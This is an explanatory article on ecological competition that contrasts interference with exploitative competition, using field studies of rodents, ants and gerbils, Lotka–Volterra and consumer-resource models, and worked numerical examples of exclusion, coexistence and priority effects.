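# Interference competition and exploitative competition for shared resources

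## What separates the two kinds of competition

Organisms that need the same food, water, light or space can harm one another in two ways. In exploitative competition, one organism harms another only by using up a resource they both need. In interference competition, one organism harms another directly, such as by attacking it, poisoning it or keeping it out of a place, apart from any harm it causes by using up resources. Both kinds of competition can affect which species live together in a habitat and which are displaced.

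In exploitative competition, one animal can leave another short of food without ever meeting it, as when rodents gather seeds by night and ants gather them by day. In *An experimental study of competition between seed-eating desert rodents and ants*, Brown and colleagues (1979) kept rodents off some 0.1-hectare plots and ants off others. Ant colonies were 71% more numerous on the plots without rodents than on untouched control plots. On the plots without ants, rodents were 20% more numerous and their combined weight was 29% higher. Seeds and annual plants were also more plentiful where the animals were absent than where both fed, so the rodents and ants very probably affected each other by reducing the food supply.

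Two gerbil species in the sand dunes of the Negev, in Israel, compete through direct encounters. *Gerbillus pyramidum* weighs about 40 g and *Gerbillus andersoni allenbyi* about 26 g, and both prefer the same half-stabilised dunes. *The Cost of Interspecific Competition in Two Gerbil Species* reports that the larger species drives the smaller one away by aggression early in the night. Ziv and colleagues (1993), in *Interference competition and temporal and habitat partitioning in two gerbil species*, found that this keeps the smaller species out of the best habitat and the best hours, although the smaller species is more energy-efficient. The smaller gerbil therefore misses out on seeds that are still in the sand.

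### Definitions, broad and narrow

The British entomologist M. V. Brian named exploitation and interference as components of competition in his 1956 paper, *Exploitation and Interference in Interspecies Competition*. Later authors kept his terms but defined them in different ways. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of interference competition*, Grether and Okamoto (2022) define exploitative competition as the depletion of a shared limiting resource, meaning one scarce enough to hold a population down. They count every costly interaction over access to a resource, except depletion, as interference, whether or not the resource is limiting or even shared. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Competition Is a Negative Interaction* restricts interference to interactions over access to a limiting resource.

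Some real cases fit only the broad definition. Suppose two bird species look alike but eat different insects, and males of one chase off males of the other by mistake. The chases use up time and energy, so they count as interference on the broad definition, even though neither species leaves the other short of any resource. Grether and Okamoto expect natural selection to end this aggression by making the two species diverge until they no longer recognise each other as rivals.

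Exploitative competition occurs only if one population reduces a shared resource enough to slow the growth of the other, as Maurer (1984) points out in *Interference and Exploitation in Bird Communities*. In several experiments in the 1970s and early 1980s, researchers kept birds away from trees and found more insects or spiders there afterwards. These results showed that birds reduce the numbers of their prey, but not that any other bird went hungry, which by Maurer's account most studies had failed to show.

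### Schoener's six mechanisms

In a 1983 review of field experiments, the American ecologist Thomas Schoener divided the two kinds further into six mechanisms: consumption, pre-emption, overgrowth, chemical harm, territoriality and encounter.

Consumption means eating or absorbing what another organism needs. Maurer cites an experimenter who removed Blue Tit broods from an English oak wood, after which Great Tit nestlings there weighed more than those in a control area. Pre-emption means taking a resource or place first so that others cannot use it, as a bird does when it settles in a nest hole. Overgrowth is common among organisms that cannot move. A coral or vine, for example, spreads over its neighbour and cuts it off from light or food. Macmillan's *Competition can occur through exploitation or direct interference* illustrates chemical harm, also called allelopathy in plants, with the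 common reed, whose roots release a substance that damages the roots of other plants. Many microbes similarly poison neighbouring cells.

Territoriality is the defence of an area. Frye (1983), in *Experimental field evidence of interspecific aggression between two species of kangaroo rat*, found that a large kangaroo rat keeps the smaller Merriam's kangaroo rat out of its home range during the autumn seed harvest. Grether and Okamoto cite a count showing that nearly a third of the 322 species of perching birds that breed in North America defend territories against at least one other species. Encounter competition is the harm that mobile animals do to each other when they meet away from any defended boundary. Maurer reports that among West African sunbirds, each species won the clashes that took place in its favoured feeding zone.

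### Territory, shade and occupied space

Several of the six do not fit neatly into either kind. Maurer places pre-emption under interference. *Interspecific Competition*, an ecology lecture text from the University of Texas, names it separately from the other two and uses the example of the rocky seashore, where the outcome often depends on who arrives first. Much of the disagreement is about whether space is a resource. If it is, a barnacle uses up its patch of rock just as a mouse uses up a seed, and the harm to latecomers is exploitative. If the resource is the plankton in the water above, the barnacle has consumed very little of it and is only blocking access to it, which looks more like interference.

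Shading raises a similar difficulty. A tall plant absorbs light that would have reached a shorter one, and in that sense it consumes a resource. But light does not build up in a shared store. The taller plant gets it first, however little the shorter one needs, so height works rather like a barrier. NC State University's *Competition*, a textbook chapter, classifies shading and overgrowth as pre-emption. Amarasekare (2002), in *Interference competition and species coexistence*, counts overgrowth as interference, along with territoriality and allelopathy.

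Hardly anyone disputes that fighting for a territory is interference, but the same behaviour can also reduce the harm from exploitative competition. The owner eats what grows inside the boundary and the excluded animal feeds elsewhere, so the two draw less on the same supplies. Grether and Okamoto stress the often overlooked point that territoriality between species lowers exploitative competition by reducing their overlap in space.

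Interference can also occur without hostility. A bird hunting insects may send them into hiding, where a second bird cannot reach them. The second bird then finds less food, even though the first ate few insects and did not attack it. Maurer calls this passive interference and warns that observers will tend to miss it because it involves no noise or display. Maurer argues that studies that saw little fighting were too quick to conclude that the birds competed by exploitation. Apparent competition is neither interference nor exploitation. It occurs when one prey species supports more predators, which then eat more of a second prey species. The two prey species may share no resource and never come into contact.

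Authors classify these cases differently because they use different criteria. Some ask whether one animal acted on the other, while others ask whether any of the resource was left to use. Textbooks often separate organisms that move from those that stay put. A more useful test for predicting who displaces whom is whether restoring the resource removes the harm. If it does, the competition was exploitative, and if the harm persists, it was interference. By this test, occupying rock is exploitation, since more bare rock would end the shortage, and defending a territory is interference, since more food inside it does not help the animal outside.

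The test is not perfect, because food can compensate for danger. *The Cost of Interspecific Competition in Two Gerbil Species* describes an experiment in which researchers added between 1 and 9 g of millet to each seed tray to measure how much food would compensate the smaller gerbil for both kinds of competition.

### Both kinds in one pair of species

An animal that drives off a rival usually then eats the food, so interference and exploitation tend to occur together. Ziv and Kotler (2003), in *Giving-up densities of foraging gerbils*, tried to trace the effect of each in Negev gerbils. In two fenced one-hectare areas, they set out trays with 3 g of millet mixed into 5 litres of sand, each under a cage with an adjustable gate. The gate admitted both species when fully open, but only the smaller one when narrowed to just under 2 cm. Each morning they weighed the remaining seeds. The amount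 left, called the giving-up density, marks the point at which foraging in a tray is no longer worth the effort, the risk of predators and the time taken from other activities.

When the enclosures held only the smaller gerbil, the position of the gate made no significant difference. After Ziv and Kotler released five large gerbils into each enclosure, the smaller species left fewer seeds behind when the gates were fully open than when they were narrow. Whether the larger gerbil had left tracks beside a particular tray did not matter, which suggests that the smaller one was responding to the state of the whole enclosure rather than to a rival at the tray. Ziv and Kotler attribute the result to both interference and exploitation. In their account, the larger gerbil forces the smaller one to forage later, after some of the seeds have been eaten, so the smaller gerbil has less food available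 and takes more from each tray. The evidence for interference comes mostly from earlier studies of when the two species are active. Tracks in the sand show that both species visited a place, but not that they were there at the same time.

### The Lotka–Volterra competition equations

Most theory of competition started from a pair of equations that contain neither seeds nor fights. They carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on them separately in the 1920s, and they extend the logistic equation, in which a population grows quickly at first and levels off as it fills its habitat. For two species they read:

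dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N₁ is the number of individuals of species 1, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which that number changes. r₁ is the species' growth rate per individual when the habitat is nearly empty, and the carrying capacity K₁ is the number at which it would level off alone. The bracket gives the remaining capacity, which is K₁ minus N₁ and minus a deduction for species 2. In that deduction, the competition coefficient α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, relative to the effect of one individual of species 1. If K₁ is 100 and α₁₂ is 0.5, then 40 individuals of species 2 slow the growth of species 1 as much as 20 of its own would, and species 1 stops growing at 80.

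The outcome depends on whether a few individuals of each species can increase where the other is already established, a test called invasion from rarity. When species 1 is very rare and species 2 is at its carrying capacity, the bracket in the first equation is close to K₁ − α₁₂K₂, so species 1 increases if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. Likewise, species 2 can invade if K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. The two tests give four possible combinations of results.

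- Species 1 can invade and species 2 cannot, and species 1 excludes species 2 whatever the starting numbers.
- Species 2 can invade and species 1 cannot, and species 2 excludes species 1.
- Each can invade the other, and the two coexist at a stable balance.
- Neither can invade, and whichever has a sufficient head start excludes the other, which ecologists call a priority effect.

When both carrying capacities are 100 and both competition coefficients are 0.5, the species settle at about 67 individuals each. If the coefficients are both 1.5 instead, the species can balance at 40 each, but any small advantage grows until one species is gone. The invasion tests do not depend on the growth rates r₁ and r₂.

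Competitive exclusion occurs when one competitor causes the other to disappear from a shared habitat. According to Macmillan's *Summary of Chapter Concepts*, the competitive exclusion principle holds that two species cannot coexist indefinitely when the same resource limits both. The principle is also called Gause's law, the Volterra–Gause principle and Grinnell's axiom. The equations show why it should hold when species compete only through resource use. Coexistence requires both invasion tests to succeed, and multiplying the two conditions gives α₁₂α₂₁ < 1. If one individual of species 2 eats as much of the single resource as two of species 1, then α₁₂ is 2 and α₂₁ is one half, so their product is exactly 1 and the condition fails.

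The principle is easier to derive algebraically than to confirm in nature. Naturalists who looked closely at related species in the same place always found some difference in how they lived, and many took this as support. *Competition and Blackbird Social Systems* objects that no two species are likely to be identical anyway, so they would differ with or without competition.

### One coefficient for two kinds of harm

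The Lotka–Volterra competition coefficient α₁₂ does not specify how a rival harms species 1. With a fitted value of 1.5, each rival could be eating 1.5 times as much as a member of species 1. It could also be eating the same amount and doing the rest of the harm by chasing, or eating nothing that species 1 needs and doing all the harm with poison. The equations produce the same curves in every case. When species 1 is near its carrying capacity, its growth rate is roughly −r₁α₁₂N₂, so a census of its decline can show the size of the rival's effect but not the cause.

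Maurer blames the equations for a mistaken impression among bird ecologists that both kinds of competition have the same results. His best example is what happens when resources are abundant. In the equations, carrying capacity is then far above present numbers, the amount subtracted for the competitor is small by comparison, and competition relaxes. That is reasonable for exploitation. Aggression, however, uses energy, which an animal can best spare when it can feed again quickly, so interference may well increase when food is abundant, provided that the food is also concentrated and predictable enough to be worth defending. Maurer admits that his scheme would be very hard to test and that the studies he reviews are not rigorous enough to do it. In one of them, Red-headed Woodpeckers in Illinois disturbed other birds in winter and did so less in the breeding season, when food was presumably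 more abundant. This appears to contradict his argument, but he suggests that the winter food was more concentrated.

Tilman (1980) calls the equations "more phenomenological than mechanistic", meaning that they describe the course of competition but not its causes. He notes that in an early case with two yeasts, they did not show how the amounts of inhibitory substances would change the result. One attempted remedy was to estimate the coefficients from how much two species overlap in their use of resources. Tilman criticizes the weak theory behind this method. It also leaves out interference, since two species with the same diet get the same coefficient whether they ignore each other or fight.

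Alternatively, a model can include the mechanism of competition explicitly. For resource use, the model tracks the resource as it falls to the level at which a population's births just balance its deaths, which Tilman labelled R*. For direct harm, *Interference Competition and Niche Theory* (Case and Gilpin, 1974) split the single competition coefficient and gave interference its own parameters, which include harm to the aggressor as well as the effect on the victim.

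## Models of competition through resource use alone

To study exploitative competition by itself, a model can track the resource and leave out every other way in which two species might affect each other:

dR/dt = D(S − R) − a₁RN₁ − a₂RN₂

dN₁/dt = N₁(ea₁R − m₁)

dN₂/dt = N₂(ea₂R − m₂)

The equations apply to a tank of water with nutrients flowing in and out. R is the concentration of the nutrient in the tank, S is its concentration in the inflow, and D is the fraction of the tank's contents that the flow replaces per unit of time. With nothing alive in the tank, R settles at S. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of individuals of the two species. Each individual of species 1 eats at the rate a₁R, so a₁ measures how well it finds food. The conversion factor e is the number of new individuals produced per unit of food, and m₁ is the death rate of species 1. Neither species' equation includes the other's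 numbers, so each can affect the other only by changing R.

### How far each species draws the resource down

Species 1 neither grows nor shrinks when births per individual, ea₁R, equal deaths per individual, m₁. This happens at the resource level

R₁* = m₁ / (ea₁)

and the same formula with the other subscript gives R₂*. A species has a low R* if it dies slowly, finds food well or turns food into offspring efficiently. The supply S does not enter the formula, although a species whose R* is above S cannot live in the tank even alone.

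A species living alone grows as long as R is above its R*, and the growing population lowers R by eating more until R reaches R*. Consumption then equals the net inflow, a₁R₁*N₁ = D(S − R₁*), and solving for N₁ gives the number of individuals the tank supports.

For an invented example, let D = 1, S = 10, e = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.1, with m₁ = 0.1 and m₂ = 0.2. The two species feed equally well, but species 2 dies twice as fast. Species 1 then has an R* of 1, and species 2 has an R* of 2. Species 1 settles at 90 individuals when alone, and species 2 settles at 40.

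### Why the lower R* wins

To test invasion from rarity, suppose species 2 has settled at 40 and holds R at 2 when one individual of species 1 arrives. Species 1 then has a birth rate of 0.2 and a death rate of 0.1, so it increases. As it does, it pulls R below 2, and births in species 2 no longer make up for deaths. If species 2 instead arrives where species 1 is established and holds R at 1, its birth rate is 0.1 and its death rate 0.2, so it declines and fails to invade.

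That leaves the cases in which both species are common at the start. A short calculation covers every case at once. Divide each species' growth rate per individual by its own ea:

(1/ea₁) × d(ln N₁)/dt = R − R₁*

(1/ea₂) × d(ln N₂)/dt = R − R₂*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the rate of change of ln N is the growth rate per individual. Subtracting the second line from the first removes R:

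d/dt [ (ln N₁)/(ea₁) − (ln N₂)/(ea₂) ] = R₂* − R₁*

If species 1 has the lower R*, the right-hand side is a positive constant, so the quantity in the square brackets rises at a steady rate for ever. N₁ cannot grow without limit because the inflow of food is finite, so the quantity can keep rising only if N₂ falls towards zero. The starting numbers affect only how long this takes. According to *Stochastic competitive exclusion leads to a cascade of species extinctions* (2016), the modern textbook version of this proof is essentially the one Volterra published in 1926.

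In the illustration, a₁ and a₂ are equal, so the ratio of N₁ to N₂ doubles about every 7 time units from the moment the two species meet. Species 1 starts with one individual and species 2 with 40. Their numbers are equal after about 37 units, at about 26 each, and species 2 falls to one individual a little after 80 units.

### How the loser disappears

Once species 1 is established at 90, each individual of species 2 finds half the food it had when its species lived alone. Its birth rate drops from 0.2 to 0.1, while its death rate stays at 0.2. Species 2 therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time and halves about every 7 units. Its members live as long as before, and species 1 does not harm them directly, but they leave too few offspring to replace themselves. In a more realistic model, hunger would also kill some adults, but species 1 would still affect species 2 only through the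 food supply.

The rate of decline is m₂ − ea₂R₁*, so for a given loser it depends on the winner's R*. If R₁* were 1.9, just below the loser's 2, species 2 would take about 69 time units to halve. If R₁* were 0.5, it would take less than 5. In this model, resource use alone cannot bring the halving time below about 3.5 units, because even if the winner left no food, the loser would have no births and would decline at its own death rate.

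Increasing the supply of the resource does not save the losing species. If S doubles to 20 after species 1 has settled, R rises towards 2, the level at which species 2 would just break even, but species 1 then multiplies to 190 and brings R back to 1. An experimenter who adds food to the shared supply to test whether restoring the resource removes the harm may therefore feed the winner instead. The test works only if the extra food reaches the loser or keeps the resource from falling again.

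### MacArthur's reduction to Lotka–Volterra form

Around 1970 the American ecologist Robert MacArthur showed how a model with an explicit resource can turn into the Lotka–Volterra equations. He assumed that the resource adjusts much faster than the populations feeding on it, so that at any moment it is in balance with however many consumers there are. Mustafin (2015), in *Coupling-induced oscillations in two intrinsically quiescent populations*, sets out the steps. MacArthur's resource is itself a living population that follows the logistic equation, with a growth rate ρ and a carrying capacity K:

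dR/dt = R[ρ(1 − R/K) − a₁N₁ − a₂N₂]

Setting this to zero gives R = K[1 − (a₁N₁ + a₂N₂)/ρ], so every additional consumer of a given species lowers the resource by the same amount. Substituting this for R in the equation for species 1 gives

dN₁/dt = N₁[ea₁K − m₁ − (ea₁K/ρ)(a₁N₁ + a₂N₂)]

Eliminating the resource from the model leaves a Lotka–Volterra equation for species 1 with the competition coefficient α₁₂ = a₂/a₁, the amount one individual of species 2 eats for every unit that one individual of species 1 eats. The coefficient for species 2 is the reciprocal, a₁/a₂. The product of the two coefficients is 1, the value at which coexistence fails.

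When the species share several resources, each coefficient depends on a sum over all of them. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024), a resource contributes more to the sum if both species use it heavily, if it is rich in energy or if it has a high carrying capacity. It contributes less if it renews quickly, because it is then harder to deplete. Sakarchi and Germain, in *MacArthur's consumer-resource model*, recommend the model because it relates the coefficients to biological properties like these. They write that interaction coefficients usually remain "biologically opaque", which makes it hard to apply findings from one habitat to another.

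The reduction is only approximate for the tank because, if the nutrient adjusts quickly, R equals DS/(D + a₁N₁ + a₂N₂), which is a curve rather than a straight line. The Lotka–Volterra equations with carrying capacities of 90 and 40 and both coefficients at 1 still predict the right winner, but they can be badly wrong about how fast the loser declines. Species 2 grows at 0.8 per unit of time in an empty tank. With that growth rate and 90 rivals present, the equations predict that it shrinks at 1.0 per unit of time, ten times the true rate. In the tank the loser can't decline faster than its death rate, but the equations set no such limit.

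The formula can also fail for MacArthur's own kind of resource, because with enough consumers it gives a negative amount of the resource. *Direct competition results from strong competition for limited resource* (2012) points out that the resource actually dies out at that point, so the Lotka–Volterra form holds only as long as the consumers don't exhaust the resource.

### What population counts can and cannot reveal

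The Lotka–Volterra model can describe competition through resource use alone, since MacArthur derived the same equations for species that do not interfere with each other. Brian, who named the two kinds of competition, held that the model describes interference only. That claim is too strong, but it is understandable because the rival's numbers enter the growth rate directly, and the harm begins as soon as the rival arrives, with no delay while the food runs down.

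Not every competition coefficient reflects resource use alone. Mustafin writes that when the resource is fast, the effects of exploitation are "indistinguishable from those of interference", and any real interference would add to the coefficient. *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management*, a study of the barred owl's effect on the northern spotted owl, treats its competition terms as the combined effect of the two. Population counts alone cannot separate exploitation from interference, so researchers have to measure the resource or prevent one of the two kinds of harm.

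*Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function* compares two ciliates, *Colpidium* and *Paramecium*, which are single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. *Colpidium* had a lower R* than *Paramecium* when the researchers counted bacteria, but not when they measured the bacteria's volume. The fitted Lotka–Volterra coefficients suggested that the two species were very similar competitors. The researchers suggest that the coefficients included some interference and so overstated the competition for food, but they had no way to subtract it. The disagreement between the two measures of R* shows that the resource can also be hard to measure.

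In MacArthur's original model, the product of the competition coefficients, α₁₂α₂₁, can equal 1 but never exceed it, however many resources there are. A priority effect, in which each species can keep the other out, requires a product above 1, so this model cannot produce one. A fitted product well above 1 counts against this simple kind of drawdown, but it does not prove interference. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* also gives a more general version in which the resources a species needs most may differ from those it depletes most. If each species mainly depletes what the other needs, the product can exceed 1 through resource use alone.

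### Limits of the R* rule

Tilman's rule that the species with the lowest R* wins can predict the outcome of competition before the species are grown together, because researchers can measure each species' R* in a separate culture. *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* (Hening and Nguyen, 2018) lists the assumptions behind this prediction, including that all individuals of a species are alike, the habitat is uniform, conditions stay constant, growth rises in proportion to the resource, and the species affect each other only through the resource. Most of the known exceptions come from dropping one of these assumptions or adding a second resource.

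When two species compete for two resources, say nitrogen and phosphorus, one may have the lower R* for nitrogen and the other the lower R* for phosphorus. Each can then run short of a different resource, and the two may coexist. In *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation*, Qi, DeMalach and colleagues (2019) note that this trade-off is necessary but not sufficient for coexistence. The outcome also depends on the ratio in which the habitat supplies the two resources and on how much of each the species consume.

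In the tank model, the losing species goes extinct no matter how S fluctuates, because R drops out of the calculation however it varies. Hening and Nguyen prove that rapid random noise of the simplest kind in the species' own growth rates still leaves at least one species extinct, though it can change which one. Such noise reduces a population's long-run growth rate by half the variance of the noise, which works like a higher death rate. In the illustration, noise with a variance of 0.3 in species 1 alone would raise its effective death rate from 0.1 to 0.25 and its effective R* from 1 to 2.5, so species 2 would win. Hening and Nguyen also find that both species can persist if the environment instead switches at random between a few distinct states, sometimes even when the same species has the advantage in every state.

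Growth that levels off when food is plentiful also allows fluctuations in food to affect the outcome of competition. One consumer may be a gleaner, which can persist on very little, and the other an opportunist, which grows faster when food is abundant. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) cites competition among phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, as an observed case. Consumers can also cause the fluctuations themselves. Abrams and Holt (2002), in *The Impact of Consumer–Resource Cycles on the Coexistence of Competing Consumers*, start with a model of two consumers and one resource, in which only one consumer's intake levels off. That consumer can cause a living resource to boom and crash in cycles. Because it gains little from the booms, the average resource level stays above its R*, which can leave enough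 for a competitor whose intake keeps rising as the resource does.

Qi and colleagues drop the assumption that both species have the same access to the resource. In their model, one species feeds first and the other gets only what is left, as herbs on a forest floor live on the light that the trees let through. The species that feeds second survives only if its R* is lower than the other's. If species 2 of the illustration feeds first, it settles at 40 individuals, as it would alone, and leaves a resource level of 2. Species 1 can live on that, but with only 10 individuals. If species 1 feeds first, it leaves a level of 1, and species 2 dies out. Pre-emption can therefore save a species that would lose under equal access, and leave the usual winner with only what that species doesn't take.

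A resource that passes through different ages or stages can also let competitors coexist. Girel and Richard (2026), in *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, model two competitors that attack the same resource at different ages, as when one predator takes young prey and another takes adults. New resource arrives at a constant rate, like algae that a river carries to the shore. If the two competitors' preferences for the various ages are proportional, one of them dies out unless they are exactly tied. If the preferences differ enough for each species to invade when rare, both persist at a stable balance that does not depend on their starting numbers. They also prove that when two species can each live alone, at least one can invade the other, so the model has no priority effects. A newcomer can best challenge an established species by taking the resource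 as young as possible, before the other can reach it.

Because species can avoid exclusion in so many ways, some ecologists object to treating it as the normal outcome. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the “Diversity Paradox”*, accept that species with identical needs cannot coexist, but doubt that this is very informative about natural communities. In a sample of recent studies, they found that on average only about 41% of the species pairs tested met the criteria for stable coexistence, although many such studies examine species that live together in nature. They acknowledge that those communities may rarely be at equilibrium, in which case some of the pairs could be moving toward exclusion. The illustration gives some idea of how long exclusion can take when the two values of R* are close.

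## Models that add direct harm and change who is excluded

When two species affect each other only through one shared resource, the species with the lower R* displaces the other, whatever their starting numbers. A species with the higher R* can survive by directly harming its rival, and sometimes it displaces the better exploiter. The outcome depends on how numerous the aggressor is and on whether attacking its rival also helps it grow. Theorists worked this out in three models published between 1974 and 2002.

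### Giving interference its own coefficient

Case and Gilpin kept the straight-line form of the Lotka–Volterra equations but counted exploitation and interference separately. In a simplified version, where species 2 is the only aggressor, the equations become:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [K₁ − N₁ − (α₁₂ + β₁₂)N₂] / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [K₂ − c₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁] / K₂

The coefficients α₁₂ and α₂₁ now cover only the use of shared resources. β₁₂ measures interference, the direct harm that each individual of species 2 does to species 1. c₂ is the resulting drop in the number of individuals that species 2 can sustain, because they use time and energy to fight. If the attacks leave more food for species 2 by reducing the numbers of species 1, species 2 makes what Case and Gilpin call a "profit".

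They concluded that natural selection favours interference when it harms the interfering species little, harms its competitor a lot, and the two species use much the same resources. An invented example shows why the overlap matters. With both carrying capacities at 100 and both values of α at 0.5, the two species settle at about 67 each. Suppose species 2 starts to interfere, with an effect of 0.3 on species 1 and a reduction of 5 in its own carrying capacity. Species 1 falls to 40, a loss of about 27 individuals. Each of those had used half as much of species 2's food as a member of species 2 does, so the loss makes room for about 13 more of species 2. Interfering takes away 5 of these, so species 2 gains about 8 and settles at 75.

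If the two species instead share little food, with both values of α at 0.1, each has about 91 individuals without interference. The same aggression again removes about 26 individuals of species 1, but the food they leave supports fewer than 3 more of species 2. Being aggressive still directly reduces species 2 by 5 individuals, so its population ends up slightly smaller than it would be without interference.

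This calculation is for the species as a whole. An individual that left the fighting to others would still share the freed food, so members may not fight even when fighting benefits the species. The problem is smaller if an aggressor can keep the freed food to itself, as the owner of a territory can.

Case and Gilpin describe interference as a likely alternative to high efficiency in exploiting resources. One possible reason is that, in the equations, an aggressor gains more from interference when α₂₁ is large, meaning that each rival eats a lot compared with a member of the aggressor's own species. A slow feeder therefore gains more by removing a fast feeder than a fast feeder gains by removing a slow one.

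A separate coefficient for interference also explains priority effects in a habitat with only one resource. With one resource, the two exploitation coefficients in MacArthur's model multiply to exactly 1. Adding any interference raises the product above 1, which rules out stable coexistence and makes a priority effect possible. *Extinction, coexistence, and localized patterns of a bacterial population with contact-dependent inhibition* contains a simple case. Two bacterial strains compete on equal terms, except that one inhibits the other's growth on contact with a strength c. The harmless strain always wins if its growth rate is more than (1 + c) times the inhibitor's, and the inhibitor always wins if it grows faster than the harmless strain. Between these limits, the winner depends on the starting numbers of each strain. If c is 0.5, a harmless strain that grows 20% faster than the inhibitor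 can still lose, but one that grows 60% faster cannot.

Case and Gilpin also applied their model to several older puzzles in ecology. One was why a species' fundamental niche, the full range of conditions in which it could live, differs from its realised niche, the part it occupies when rivals are present. Another was how a "prudent predator", which leaves much of its prey uneaten, can persist when a greedier competitor should be able to live on the leftovers. Interference could explain both, because an aggressor can keep a rival away from food the aggressor leaves uneaten.

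### A better fighter against a better exploiter

Vance (1984), in *Interference Competition and the Coexistence of Two Competitors on a Single Limiting Resource*, modelled the resource as well as the competitors. The resource does not accumulate, and it reaches organisms that stay in one place, such as plants in sunlight or seabed animals that filter particles from the water. Vance used general functions for growth, feeding, resource availability and interference rather than particular formulas, so the results apply to a wide range of species. According to Grether and Okamoto's summary, a superior fighter can drive a superior exploiter extinct, and which of the two survives can depend on their starting numbers.

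The tank from the illustration gives similar results, although its nutrient does accumulate. Species 1 is the better exploiter, with an R* of 1, and has 90 individuals when alone. Species 2 has an R* of 2 and settles at 40. Now let each individual of species 2 lower the growth rate of species 1 by an amount h, for example by killing some of its members:

dN₁/dt = N₁(ea₁R − m₁ − hN₂)

The equations for species 2 and the resource are unchanged. All the numbers are still invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

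Suppose species 2 has settled at 40 and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. Without interference they would grow at 0.1 per unit of time. Interference reduces that rate by 40h, so they increase only if h is below 0.0025. At h = 0.002 they still invade, but their growth rate falls to 0.02. At h = 0.003 their growth rate is −0.02 and they die out, although there is twice as much food as they need to break even.

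Species 2 gains nothing from h when it is the newcomer. If a few of its members arrive among 90 of species 1, they find too little food to survive and do too little harm to species 1 to change the resource level much. At h = 0.003, therefore, neither species can invade the other, and the result is a priority effect. The two can in principle balance at about 33 individuals of species 2 and 7 of species 1, but any small departure from that balance grows until one species is gone.

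Interference that reduces the attacker's own fitness therefore works as a defence for a species that is already common. *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition* proves a general version of this for microbes. A rare strain with a weapon can't invade a community unless it could also have invaded without it. The weapon's benefit grows with the number of cells that carry it, so a rare attacker loses fitness and gains almost nothing in return. In that model, a newcomer succeeds by having enough of a nutrient that it can use and the residents can't. If the residents produce toxins, it must also grow fast enough to outpace its losses.

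An established species is also less able to exclude a competitor when fighting raises its own death rate. If fighting raised the death rate of species 2 from 0.2 to 0.22, its population would settle at about 35 individuals and leave a resource level of 2.2. Species 2 would then need an h above about 0.0034 to keep species 1 out, so the level of aggression that was enough before would no longer be enough.

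With interference, a larger supply of the resource also makes an established aggressor harder to displace. Doubling S from 10 to 20 does not prevent the loser's exclusion under resource use alone, but it raises the number of individuals of species 2 that the tank supports from 40 to 90. They still hold the resource at 2, so a newcomer of species 1 finds no more food than before but faces more than twice as many attackers. Species 2 can now keep it out with an h of only about 0.0011.

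### Vance's condition for coexistence

Vance also proved that two species can coexist on a single resource, reaching the same stable balance from any starting numbers. The proof requires each species to interfere with its own feeding more than with the other's, by enough to cancel the advantage of the more efficient exploiter.

In the tank example, species 2 can invade only if species 1 harms its own members at least about three times as much as it harms species 2. Suppose that species 2 harms no one, and that each individual of species 1 lowers its own species' growth rate by 0.005, perhaps because its members fight over feeding places. Species 1 then settles at 30 individuals instead of 90 and leaves a resource level of 2.5, which is more than species 2 needs. Species 2 can invade if species 1 does not harm it, or if each individual of species 1 lowers species 2's growth rate by less than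 about 0.0017. If the reduction were 0.003, species 1 would still harm its own members more than its rival, but it would keep the rival out.

Grether and Okamoto call the condition rather improbable and know of no documented case that meets it. *Predator interference and complexity–stability in food webs* reports a count that is consistent with their view. Among 193 pairwise interactions in a community of plant-eating insects, interference between species was stronger than interference within a species in about 50% of cases and equally strong in another 11%. Interference within a species was stronger in the remaining cases, roughly two in five, but Vance's condition requires this of both species in a pair, and by a sufficient margin. The count covers only one community, however, and such surveys are very rare, according to the same paper.

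### Interference that also brings a gain

In the tank, h lowers the growth of species 1 but adds nothing directly to the growth of species 2. Amarasekare built a model with an explicit living or non-living resource to distinguish this costly interference from beneficial interference, in which attacks also make the aggressor grow faster. Eating or parasitising a competitor is beneficial interference. Ecologists call it intraguild predation when a predator and its prey also compete for the same food.

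Amarasekare found that two species cannot coexist under costly interference even when one is better at exploiting the resource and the other is better at fighting. The invasion tests for the tank show why. A rare species does too little damage to change its surroundings, so its own aggression does not help it invade. It must be able to live on what the established species leaves, and only the species with the lower R* can do that. At most one species can therefore invade, so the only possible outcomes are exclusion of the worse exploiter and a priority effect.

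Beneficial interference changes the test for the worse exploiter, since even a single newcomer can feed on its rivals. Let each individual of species 1 raise the growth rate of species 2 by b:

dN₂/dt = N₂(ea₂R − m₂ + bN₁)

Without eating species 1, a few individuals of species 2 that arrive among 90 of species 1 would decline at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Eating species 1 adds 90b to their growth rate, so they increase if b is above about 0.0011. Their prey is most plentiful when they are rare. The table gives the outcomes for some values of h and b.

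| Harm to species 1 (h) | Gain to species 2 (b) | Can species 1 invade? | Can species 2 invade? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | No | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 0.002 | 0 | Yes | No | Species 1 excludes species 2, more slowly |
| 0.003 | 0 | No | No | Priority effect |
| 0.002 | 0.0015 | Yes | Yes | Coexistence, with about 37 of species 1 and 22 of species 2 |
| 0.003 | 0.0015 | No | Yes | Species 2 excludes species 1 |

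In the last row, the worse exploiter displaces the better one from any starting numbers, even if only a few of its members arrive. Costly interference alone cannot produce this outcome in the tank. At the coexistence equilibrium in the row above, the resource level is about 1.4, which is between the two species' R* values. Species 1 therefore has more food than it needs to break even, and the surplus offsets its losses to attack. Species 2 has less than it needs and makes up the difference by attacking.

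*Non-linearity, variability and diversity*, a set of lecture slides by Amarasekare, gives the conditions for coexistence through intraguild predation. The prey must be the better competitor for the shared resource, and the predator must gain enough from eating the prey. If the two compete equally well for the resource, the predator has the overall advantage and excludes its prey.

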